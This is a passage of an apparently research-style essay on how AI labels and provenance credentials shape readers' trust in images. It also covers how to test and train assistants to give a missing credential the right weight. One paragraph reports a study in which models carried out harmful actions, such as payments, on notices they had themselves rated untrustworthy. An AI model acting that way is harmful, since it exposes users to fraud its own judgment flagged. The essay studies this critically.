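Some gain is justified. Half of the twelve pictures were authentic, but once three AI pictures had been labelled, six of the remaining nine were authentic, or 67%. A reader who knew this and had no other clues should have raised the estimate for an unlabelled picture by 17 percentage points. If the ratings are read as probabilities, participants raised theirs by about two points, so they didn't treat a missing label as proof of authenticity. Their caution was reasonable, since they didn't know how many AI pictures were unlabelled and could probably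 judge some pictures without help.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Seeing labels on some of the AI content made people see unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share the labelled posts, even when the claims in them were true.

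Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled synthetic images. They attribute this to labels making people more likely to take an unlabelled picture as human-made, but also more sceptical in general, with the two effects cancelling out. If this explanation is right, the balance could shift as people get used to labels.

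Explaining how labels work may not stop readers from trusting unlabelled material more. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research found that warnings on some disputed items made the others more credible, even after the researchers had explained their labelling policy to participants. An assistant that explains its detector's limits therefore can't assume that readers will give the right weight to a result that finds nothing.

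### Labels that readers take as a verdict on the claim

Readers seem to treat a missing AI label as evidence about whether a caption is true, though it isn't. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested how labels affect readers in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study led by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. They asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge the claims in 24 simulated social media posts, which combined human-made and AI-generated images with true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the first group with the other two together.

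| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on readers' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | False | More readers recognised the claim as false |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer readers believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | More readers believed the claim |
| Human-made | True | No significant difference |

The benefit in the first row was small. Readers correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image and 82.1% of those with an unlabelled one. Across all posts, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure where 0 means guessing, while the group without labels scored 0.47.

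The third row matters most for the flood photograph. An old photograph of a real flood captioned with yesterday's date is still human-made, so no AI detector should flag it. An assistant that answers "no sign of AI" may make the false caption more believable, so it should add in the same answer that it hasn't checked the date or place.

Readers also relied on labels that were wrong. In the group with labelling errors, readers were more likely to believe a false claim when the AI image with it was missing its label. Yet 76% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 14% didn't. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how much protection labels give them.

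Changing what readers believe about a source doesn't always change what they conclude. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested policy messages that were labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share. This result may not carry over to pictures, because a photograph's value as evidence depends on its origin, while an argument can be persuasive regardless of who wrote it.

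### What readers make of an incomplete record

Provenance displays can cause more distrust than AI labels do. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) had 595 people in the US and UK rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, then rate them again with panels showing the origin and editing history of each image or video. About half of the participants saw some panels that described the provenance record as "incomplete" or "invalid".

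The panels helped people judge deceptive composites, which are pictures combined from several sources. Their ratings of the attached claims moved 0.8 to 0.9 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale. But the warnings about flawed records also lowered ratings of honest posts. The table shows how much ratings dropped when the same post had a warning instead of a normal panel.

| Post | Did it match its claim? | Status shown | Trust | Perceived accuracy |
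| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News article | Yes | Incomplete | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Another news article | Yes | Invalid | −1.13 | −1.16 |
| Video | No | Invalid | −0.81 | −0.54 |

The lower accuracy rating for the video was justified, because the video didn't match its claim, but for the two honest articles the warnings moved readers further from the truth. Since many credentials break for innocent reasons, a drop of more than one point on a five-point scale is much too large in most cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content. One participant couldn't tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check had gone wrong. Another wanted "incomplete" replaced with "something more condemning".

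Changing the icon or name of the display made no significant difference. A plain explanation might have more effect, and an assistant has space to give one. If the status code supports it, a reader learns much more from "Somebody probably resized this file after it was signed" than from "invalid credential".

### The effect of authenticity labels on everything else

Readers trust a news outlet more when it displays a valid provenance record. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway. Some previews had no credential, and others had a logo, a short summary of the image's source or a full panel with details of verification and edits. On a seven-point scale, trust in the news outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo, 0.29 with the summary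 and 0.50 with the full panel.

Outlets that people already trusted less, such as *The Sun* in Britain, gained slightly more trust. This is awkward because a credential on a picture doesn't show that the outlet's reporting is accurate. Trattner and colleagues also had to fill in some of the panel's missing details themselves, so readers were responding to how thorough it looked. Someone who faked such a panel on a website might gain some of the same trust.

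AI labels and authenticity labels, like the signals they are based on, should have opposite effects on unlabelled pictures. Labelling AI images removes fakes from the unlabelled group, while labelling camera photographs removes genuine pictures from it.

Nobody seems to have measured that second effect directly for provenance labels on images. The closest evidence is a 2020 experiment on news headlines by Pennycook and colleagues, as summarised by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings more believable. When the researchers also put "Verified" labels on some headlines, this effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues found that posts with a normal panel earned 0.08 points more trust when other posts in the feed had flawed records, but every post in that round had some kind of record, so they didn't compare signed posts with unsigned ones.

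Data from Trattner and colleagues might give a first answer. Participants rated two outlets, mostly with different levels of provenance detail. If people trusted an outlet without credentials less after seeing one that had them, that would suggest the second effect.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" labels as a way to stop unlabelled pictures from gaining trust. At present, such labels could easily reduce that trust too much. In the November news crawl, 0.54% of images had credentials. At that rate, a missing credential should lower a 90% estimate by about 0.05 percentage points. If authenticity labels reduced trust in unlabelled pictures by as much as AI labels raised it in the German experiment, the drop would be 1.9 points, which might look negligible in a survey but would be almost 40 times what the evidence justifies.

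### Real photographs that readers doubt

Many readers already doubt real photographs, even without a detector's verdict. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults an article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line stating its source. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated.

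| Image shown | Readers who called it AI-generated |
| --- | --- |
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% |

Without a source line, readers were about equally likely to call the real photograph and the AI image AI-generated, so their suspicion was almost no evidence of where a picture came from. The question offered only yes or no, so the 47.2% includes many people who were guessing. The figure was 4.3 points lower with the agency's credit, but with roughly 700 readers in each group, a difference that size could be due to chance.

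People who thought the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter and rated its quality lower, even when the photograph was real. Some of them may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet. Adena and colleagues partly addressed this with a statistical method that used only the differences in belief caused by the randomly assigned labels. They still found evidence that believing an image is AI-generated lowers an outlet's perceived quality, but the result for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be conclusive.

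Readers' trust in an item can also depend on what they believe about the material around it. The eye-tracking paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. An assistant that opens every answer by warning that AI images are common may therefore encourage distrust of a picture before giving any evidence about it.

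People accused of wrongdoing can exploit this distrust. When everyone knows that AI can fabricate evidence, they can escape accountability by calling true evidence fake. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, calls this by its common name, the "liar's dividend". The false accusations against the Minab and McConnell photographs show how readily such doubts spread. LeeYouk adds that spectacular AI images of war may lead people to expect destruction to look more dramatic, so that real footage seems unconvincing.

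Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the strategy in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals and then a hypothetical response from the politician. Claiming that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when it was video. The experiments ran before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection against such claims now.

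A person's denial that a video is genuine should hardly change an estimate by itself, because a guilty person has almost as much reason to deny a genuine video as an innocent person has to deny a fabricated one. Suppose that 90% of people shown in genuine incriminating videos would call them fake, and that everyone shown in a fabricated one would. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.9, and a 90% estimate that the video is genuine falls to 89%. A missing credential also changes the estimate little if few such videos have one. Yet the denial and the missing credential together can seem like good evidence that the video is fake, especially if an assistant repeats that the credential is missing without saying how common unsigned video is.

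### When an AI model gives the verdict

Early evidence on AI fact-checks was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines along with fact-checks written by an early version of ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

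The model's mistakes explain part of this result. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. The effect of uncertain verdicts is a problem for provenance checks, where "I can't tell" is often the correct answer. Readers may take that answer as mild evidence that a picture is authentic, so an assistant should name what would settle the question, such as the original file or an earlier copy.

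That model is now several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often current assistants err. Readers' responses to errors may have changed less. In the CISPA study, which ran much later, people still relied on labels after the researchers made a third of them wrong.

There is also good evidence that AI answers can improve people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The model could answer each person's reasons with specific facts.

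These results probably differ largely because of the evidence available to the model. Established conspiracy theories have a long public record of counter-evidence, but a photograph of yesterday's flood may have none. An assistant should therefore help most when it can point to something the reader can inspect, such as a matching photograph from another witness. If it has only a missing credential to go on, a confident verdict would make readers surer than the evidence justifies.

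### A small bias across fifty million checks

On 26 May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced on X that people had used SynthID verification in Gemini more than 50 million times to check whether something was AI-generated. Google was also bringing the feature to Search and Chrome. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the count covers images, video and audio. It must include repeated checks of the same file and people trying out the feature, so it is a count of answers rather than distinct files. At this scale, even a small bias could affect many answers.

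Suppose an assistant assumes that 11% of genuine pictures carry a readable credential, when almost none do, and that fabricated ones never carry any signal. Each time it finds nothing, it multiplies the odds that the picture is genuine by 0.89. A picture that should get a 53% chance of being genuine gets 50%. If the assistant calls everything below 50% "probably fake", this bias changes its verdict to "probably fake" for every unsigned picture with a correct estimate between 50% and 53%.

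Suppose that 2% of the 50 million checks, or one million, fall in that range, and that the correct estimates of the probability that a picture is genuine average 51.5%. About 515,000 of the pictures are then genuine and 485,000 are fabricated. An unbiased assistant would always say "probably real" and be wrong 485,000 times, while the biased assistant would always say "probably fake" and be wrong 515,000 times.

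The total number of errors rises by only 30,000, or 0.06% of all checks, so the bias would barely change an overall accuracy score. But the kind of error changes greatly, because the biased assistant calls genuine pictures fake 515,000 times when the unbiased one would have accepted them. All of those pictures are unsigned, and many will come from people who have no way to sign.

An assistant that treats "nothing found" as strong evidence that a picture is genuine will accept many fakes, as tests with Sora videos suggest some assistants did.

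These errors are also harder to correct than the same number of mistakes by separate people. If 1,000 people judge the flood photograph independently, each with a 1% chance of error, about ten will be wrong and the others can correct them. If all 1,000 ask one assistant that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, the average number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that everyone is wrong and nobody in the group has a different answer to offer.

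Assistants don't always give everyone the same answer. Gemini gave three different answers about the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Random variation like this means that users don't all get the same error, but it doesn't remove a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction. People may also mistake repeated answers for independent confirmation, although a second user's answer from the same assistant about the same file adds very little evidence.

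A wrong verdict can mislead people who never ran a check. The detector score for the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu, for example, spread on social media. A biased tool can therefore mislead more people than the number of checks it runs.

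## How to measure whether a model gives missing provenance the right weight

A bias against unsigned pictures may barely change a model's overall accuracy, so a test has to isolate it. The simplest way is to show the model the same picture several times, vary only the result of the provenance check, and measure how much its estimate changes. No one seems to have published such a test for missing credentials, but researchers have used most of the necessary methods on other kinds of evidence.

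### A paired test

The tester collects genuine and fabricated pictures with known histories, each with a caption, a named source and a route by which it reached the user. For each picture, the tester writes five prompts that differ only in the provenance result. In each prompt, the tester asks the model for the probability that the picture is what its caption says it is.

| Version | Information about the check | How the estimate should change |
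| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreported | None | This is the starting estimate |
| Nothing found | A named tool ran and found no signal it could read | Multiply the odds by (1 − g) ÷ (1 − f) |
| Capture credential | The tool found a valid, trusted record from a camera | Up, depending on the misuse rate |
| AI-origin mark | The tool found a mark for a wholly AI-generated picture | Sharply down, if the caption presents a photograph |
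| Check failed | The tool did not respond | No change |

All five prompts need the same background, including any adoption rates. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the missing credential or the extra background changed the estimate.

The second version should state outright that the tool found nothing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at noticing omitted information and do much better when placeholders mark the gaps. If the tool's response just leaves a field empty, a model that overlooks the gap may seem to give missing credentials no weight.

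Each prompt belongs in a separate conversation because earlier questions affect later answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked models which of two hospital workers was the doctor, before and after revealing that one had performed surgery. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first asked to estimate how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When that question came last, the median was 95%.

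The result of the provenance check should also reach the model as a tool response, as it would in a real product. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models the same new fact after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the second wording moved the estimate 2 to 9 percentage points less. So a model that gives little weight to a user's remark that "there's no watermark" may only be discounting hearsay.

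A sixth prompt can serve as a control by reporting that the file's comment field is empty, which has almost no bearing on whether the picture is genuine. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) used similar controls, such as a professional page layout with no outlet named, when testing how a news outlet's name affects models. If an empty comment field lowers the estimate as much as a missing credential does, the model is probably reacting to the negative wording.

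### The implied likelihood ratio

The model's implied likelihood ratio is its odds after the report divided by its odds before. Suppose it rates the flood photograph 80% likely to be genuine when the prompt doesn't mention a check, and 60% when the tool found nothing. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1, so the implied likelihood ratio is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375.

We can use this ratio to calculate how common credentials would have to be for the model's update to be correct. If no fabricated pictures carry a mark, a ratio of 0.375 is correct only when 62.5% of genuine pictures carry a readable credential. If 30% of fabricated pictures carry a mark, about 74% of genuine ones would need a credential. At the 0.54% rate that IPTC found on news sites in November, and with no marks on fabricated pictures, the estimate should have fallen only from 80% to 79.9%.

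The drop in percentage points is a poor substitute for the ratio. A 20-point drop implies a ratio of 0.43 if the model starts at 50%, but 0.16 if it starts at 95%. If the adoption rates are the same, the ratio should be the same wherever the model starts, so the tester should include pictures with different starting estimates. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's change in odds into the effect of the new evidence and a change in how much the model relies on its original view, which is zero in a correct update.

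The tester should average the logarithms of the ratios to summarise results across many pictures. If the correct ratio is 1, ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite errors. Their logarithms average to zero, whereas the ratios themselves average to 1.25, which would suggest a bias towards trust.

Asking the model for the ratio directly would be quicker but less reliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that models asked for the logarithm of the ratio in one step gave inflated values, often in the wrong direction.

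Rounded answers limit the test's precision. If a model lowers its estimate from 90% to 89%, the smallest step in whole percentages, the implied ratio is 0.90, as if 10% of genuine pictures carried credentials. A model that answers 90% both times might be assuming any rate from 0 to about 5%. Pictures with starting estimates near 50% and answers with decimals both allow finer measurement.

Answers of 0% or 100% are worse because they make the ratio impossible to calculate. Jhang got fewer of them by asking models for five candidate estimates, each with a weight, and averaging them, but most models then changed their estimates less in response to the evidence.

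The tester can also check whether the model's answers are consistent, without knowing any real adoption rate. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability that a picture is a real photograph before the provenance check, then 60% if the tool finds nothing, 99% if it finds a capture credential and 5% if it finds an AI-origin mark. The 80% must be an average of the other three figures, weighted by how likely each result is, so these answers are consistent only if the model's estimate of the share of such pictures with a capture credential is at least 51%. If it elsewhere gives that share as about 5%, its answers are inconsistent.

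### Varying the adoption rate, source and route

A model can get one ratio right by accident, so the tester should repeat the test with different adoption rates in the prompt. The table starts from 80% and assumes that fabricated pictures never carry a signal. Its last column shows the error of a model that always answers 60% when the tool finds nothing.

| Genuine pictures with a readable credential | Correct estimate after finding nothing | Error of a model that always answers 60% |
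| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.54% | 79.9% | 19.9 points too low |
| 10% | 78.3% | 18.3 points too low |
| 50% | 66.7% | 6.7 points too low |
| 62.5% | 60.0% | None |
| 90% | 28.6% | 31.4 points too high |
| 99% | 3.8% | 56.2 points too high |

The same habit produces false distrust when few genuine pictures carry credentials and false reassurance when nearly all do.

The prompt should tell the model to assume that the rates are correct, because doubting them changes the right answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the formula for a coin. If someone is told that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and thinks this figure has an 80% chance of being right and is otherwise uninformative, they should predict heads with a probability of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

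A second round should leave out the rates, to test whether the model's own estimate of current adoption is realistic. A model could use the supplied rates correctly in the first round and still give missing credentials far too much weight in the second, because it estimates that half of all phones sign their photographs.

To test whether a model accounts for source and route, the tester can keep the picture and caption fixed and change one detail, such as whether the user has an agency's original file or only a screenshot of it. If the agency signs nearly everything, a model that gives both files the same ratio is ignoring the route.

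*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests a related skill: deciding, with or without an explanation of the rule, whether an observed absence justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. Those two labels suit records that are either complete or not. During partial adoption, however, a missing credential usually provides some evidence without justifying a negative answer, so the paired test needs to use probabilities.

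### Scores that need the true answer

The implied ratio measures only the weight of the missing credential. Other measures compare the model's estimates with what the pictures really were.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, counting genuine as 1 and fabricated as 0, so lower is better. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the picture is genuine and 0.81 if it is fabricated, while an estimate of 60% scores 0.16 if genuine and 0.36 if fabricated. If nine in ten such pictures are genuine, always answering 90% gives an average score of 0.09, and always answering 60% gives 0.18. Statisticians call the score proper because the honest estimate gives the best average.

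The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the truth. If a picture is fabricated, raising the model's confidence that it is genuine from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% confidence, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

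A small bias is hard to detect with either score. A model that rates every unsigned picture 5 percentage points too low adds only 0.0025 to its average Brier score, an increase that random variation could easily hide.

Calibration error measures how far a model's probability estimates are from the actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 unsigned pictures a 60% chance of being genuine and 180 of them are, the gap for that group is 30 points. The overall error is the average gap across all groups. The tester should calculate it separately for unsigned, signed and marked pictures, because opposite errors can cancel. For example, if the model gives 80% to 100 unsigned pictures, of which 90 are genuine, and to 100 signed ones, of which 70 are genuine, it looks perfectly calibrated overall.

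The false-distrust rate is the share of unsigned genuine pictures that the model gives less than a 50% chance of being genuine, and the false-reassurance rate is the share of unsigned fabricated pictures that it gives more than a 50% chance. Some of these errors have nothing to do with provenance, so the relevant measure is the change in each rate once the model learns that the tool found nothing. Suppose false distrust rises from 8% to 18% and false reassurance falls from 40% to 30%. Both rates change by 10 percentage points, but among 1,000 unsigned pictures of which 900 are genuine, the model now wrongly doubts 90 more genuine pictures and accepts only 10 fewer fakes.

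### Why a test needs genuine pictures

A model that called every picture fake would get a perfect score on a test made only of fakes. NewsGuard's Sora test contained only fakes, so it couldn't show whether models mistake genuine content for fakes. Because the Tow Center's ten photographs were all genuine, its test couldn't show whether models accept fakes as genuine.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test models only on fakes. The study tested 19 models on 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI versions of those photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI portraits but accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait and wrongly flagged 22.7% of the real ones.

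Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell fabricated pictures from genuine ones from its tendency to favour one answer. Suppose model A flags 90% of fabricated pictures and 40% of genuine ones, while model B flags 60% and 10%. The tester converts each rate to a z-value, its position on a standard bell curve. For A, these are 1.28 and −0.25. Discrimination, written d′, is the first minus the second, or 1.53. Bias, written c, is minus their average, or −0.51, and a negative value means the model tends to answer "fake". Model B has the same d′, but its c is 0.51, so it tends to answer "genuine".

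Model B is as good as model A at telling fabricated pictures from genuine ones (both have a discrimination of 1.53), but it has a bias of +0.51. Each model gets 75% right when half the pictures are fabricated. When only one in ten is fabricated, A gets 63% right and B gets 87%.

*Generative AI Literacy Training* (2026) used this method to check whether a course for intelligence analysts had only made them more suspicious. This was a risk because the course showed them 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. Their discrimination between AI and real images rose by 0.36, while their shift towards answering "AI" was small and not statistically significant.

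Measuring discrimination and bias separately is especially useful for missing credentials. If every picture in a set is unsigned and comes from the same kind of source, the model gets the same "nothing found" message for all of them, which can't help it tell genuine pictures from fakes. Adding the message should therefore leave discrimination unchanged. If few genuine pictures of that kind carry credentials and few fakes carry marks, bias should hardly change either, and a clear shift towards "fake" would be false distrust.

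### How models use base rates and sources

Early work gave little reason to expect models to weigh provenance sensibly. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 contentious questions, with one web passage supporting each side. The models mostly followed the passage that was more relevant to the question, and adding scientific references to a passage didn't make it more persuasive. The models' own ratings of how convincing a passage was hardly matched how often it changed their answers, which is another reason to measure changes in a model's estimates instead of asking the model about them.

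*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the result closest to the case of a missing credential. The study gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting claims about a fictional person or thing, one with a source and the other marked "No source available". Every model favoured the claim with a source, even though the sources were invented and included random social media usernames. A model with the same preference might penalise an unsigned picture for lacking a label that would have proved little.

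Models are less responsive to how reliable a real source is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news site gave a different one, and asked again. The models shifted their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is consistent with the finding of Schuster and colleagues, because a model can tell a government agency from a username by the name alone but must already know which news sites are reliable.

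Ashkinaze and colleagues also distinguished between models misjudging a site's reliability and models failing to act on their own judgment. When the models were asked to rate each site first, their ratings agreed moderately with expert ratings (a correlation of 0.41), but only partly predicted how far the models moved (0.46). A tester could make the same distinction for provenance by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how often genuine and fabricated pictures carry readable signals, and then comparing the ratio calculated from those rates with the implied ratio.

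The gap between recognising a cue and using it varies widely between models. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used text scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record. It then swapped the records and counted how often the model's choice switched with them.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
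| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

A bigger change isn't necessarily better. The models had to choose between two answers, so one could switch completely when its estimate moved only from 51% to 49%. The results show that asking a model whether adoption rates matter won't reveal whether it uses them.

Evidence on base rates is mixed too. *BASIL* (2025) and *CogBias* (2026) summarise earlier studies in which models did poorly at Bayesian reasoning, including one where GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *CogBias* adds that models do better with counts, such as "9 in 1,000", than with percentages, so a tester should try both. In the hospital task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the answers that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, but almost every response included the claim that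 nurses never perform surgery, which made the problem easy.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested updating on harder material. Models estimated whether a biological hypothesis was true as they read up to 16 experimental results. The researchers compared the implied ratio for each step with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Every model tended to overreact. The worst, an open model answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than those from always answering 50%.

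If models overreact to missing credentials in the same way, they will wrongly distrust genuine content while adoption is low. For example, if a model's updates are twice as large as they should be in log-odds, a model that lowered its estimate from 80% to 60% should have lowered it only to 71%.

Telling a model to be careful may not help. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models combine estimates from four sources, one of which sometimes cited impossible statistics. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on that source from 0.67 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means following it completely. But it also cut reliance from 0.68 to 0.50 when the same source cited valid statistics. A prompt that warns a model about fakes could similarly reduce false reassurance by increasing false distrust, so a tester should always report both.

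### Following one file from creation to dispute

The evidence of a picture's provenance can change during a dispute about it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes a benchmark that follows one file from creation to a contested decision. The testers record the file's full history, send it through a realistic workflow, and show each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. Finally, the testers remove a record, introduce a conflict, revoke a key or add valid counterevidence, and check whether the decision changes as the known history requires.

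A phone that signs its pictures could take the flood photograph, and a messaging app could then strip the credential. When the model learns that no credential was found, its estimate that the photograph is genuine should hardly move. The estimate should rise when the witness supplies the original with a valid credential. If the phone maker then revokes the certificate because of a flaw, the estimate should return roughly to where it began. A model that started at 90% and ended at 70% would be treating the revocation as evidence of forgery.

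The testers could also reorder events that don't depend on each other, since the same evidence should lead to the same final estimate. Igoe and colleagues found that some models gave too much weight to whatever came first.

Because the testers know which files started with a signal, they can also count how many signals survive each route, which helps them estimate g for that route.

### Uncertain truth, familiar images and unstable answers

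Testers often can't be sure which pictures are genuine. Fact-checkers' verdicts leave out the cases they couldn't settle, which may be the hardest, and a verdict may have relied on missing provenance. Testers can avoid relying on verdicts by photographing scenes themselves and making their own fakes, though staged pictures may be easier to judge than pictures from real disputes. Measuring the implied ratio avoids part of the problem, because when the prompt gives the adoption rates, the correct ratio doesn't depend on whether a particular picture is genuine.

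A model may also have seen the pictures during training. Kim and colleagues note that their real portraits came from a public dataset, and that a public website had displayed all the test images since August 2025. If a model recognises a picture, its estimate may already be close to 0% or 100%, so the missing credential will seem to have no effect. The best remedy is to use new, unpublished pictures and to turn web search off unless the test is meant to include it.

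Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. When Kim and colleagues varied the four labelled example portraits in the prompt, models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images over six runs. Some of this variation was random, since GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers between two runs with identical prompts, compared with 11.4% between two runs with different examples. A tester therefore needs to repeat identical prompts and try several wordings before attributing a change to the missing credential.

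Instructions can also change how much weight a model gives provenance. In *Brand-as-Memory*, telling models to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence in the article removed 89% of the outlet's influence. A result from a model tested without instructions may therefore not apply to an assistant that has standing instructions.

The probability a model states may differ from what its ordinary answer conveys. Jhang cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found a gap between models' internal probabilities and the confidence readers took from the models' explanations. A model might lower its stated estimate only from 80% to 79% but write that the picture "has no verifiable origin and should be treated with caution".

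The tester can collect ordinary answers without asking for a number, then have readers who haven't seen the model's estimates judge from each answer how likely the picture is to be genuine. If the readers' average falls from 75% without a provenance result to 50% with "nothing found", the prose implies a likelihood ratio of 0.33. The model's stated numbers look almost correct, but the ratio implied by its prose would be right only if at least two-thirds of genuine pictures carried credentials.

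## How a model could be trained to give missing provenance the right weight

No published work seems to have trained a model directly to weigh a missing credential. Researchers have trained models on related skills, such as updating by Bayes' rule, stating their confidence honestly and refusing false instructions. A developer could adapt those methods, but would first have to decide what a good answer looks like.

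### What a good answer contains

Suppose a relative forwarded the flood photograph through a messaging app. The assistant ran two provenance tools, which found nothing, and then searched the web. A good answer might read:

> "I found neither Content Credentials nor OpenAI's watermark. That is almost no evidence either way, because few phones sign their photographs and messaging apps can remove the signature. But it rained heavily in the town yesterday, and the local newspaper has its own picture of the same street under water. I think there's about a 90% chance that this photograph is genuine. If your relative can get the original file, I can check that too."

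A bad answer might read:

> "I found no Content Credentials or watermark, so I can't verify this image. It may be AI-generated, and you should treat it with caution."

Each statement in the bad answer is defensible, but together they present the missing credential as a reason for doubt. The answer also doesn't mention how rare credentials are and offers no other evidence. An answer that called the content real because it showed no sign of AI would be just as bad.

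The 90% in the good answer comes from the rain and the newspaper's picture. Without such evidence, or any idea of how often similar pictures are fake, the assistant should decline to give a number and explain what would help.

The model shouldn't rely on how the picture looks instead. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing AI image detectors, includes closely matched real and AI images processed in ways that make detection harder. The best detector scored 0.752 on the processed images from open-source generators, which means that, given one real and one AI image, it would rate the AI image as more suspicious about 75% of the time. Processing also made detectors wrongly flag more real images.

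An assistant's actions should match its estimate too. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate the credibility of false notices and then to act on them, for example by making a payment. The models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had rated untrustworthy. So a model trained only to state good probabilities might still publish a picture it considers fake.

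### Supervised examples with known rates

The simplest training set is simulated, because the developer knows every rate in it. For each case, a program picks a type of source and sets the prior and the readable rates, g for genuine pictures and f for fabricated ones. It then decides at random whether the picture is genuine and whether it arrives with a signal. Finally, it writes the case as a user's question with a tool response and calculates the correct probability, which the model learns to predict.

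The cases should come in contrasting pairs, such as an original file from an outlet that signs nearly everything and a screenshot of the same picture. A result of "nothing found" might lower a 90% estimate to 21% for the original but should leave it unchanged for the screenshot. A model that had learned a fixed penalty would therefore get at least one of them wrong.

The developer could also train the model on whether each simulated case is genuine or fabricated, using a proper scoring rule to penalise the probability it gives. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends this direct method over reinforcement learning when the right label is known, because it reaches the same optimum with less random noise. It also warns that rewarding only correct verdicts should make a model overconfident.

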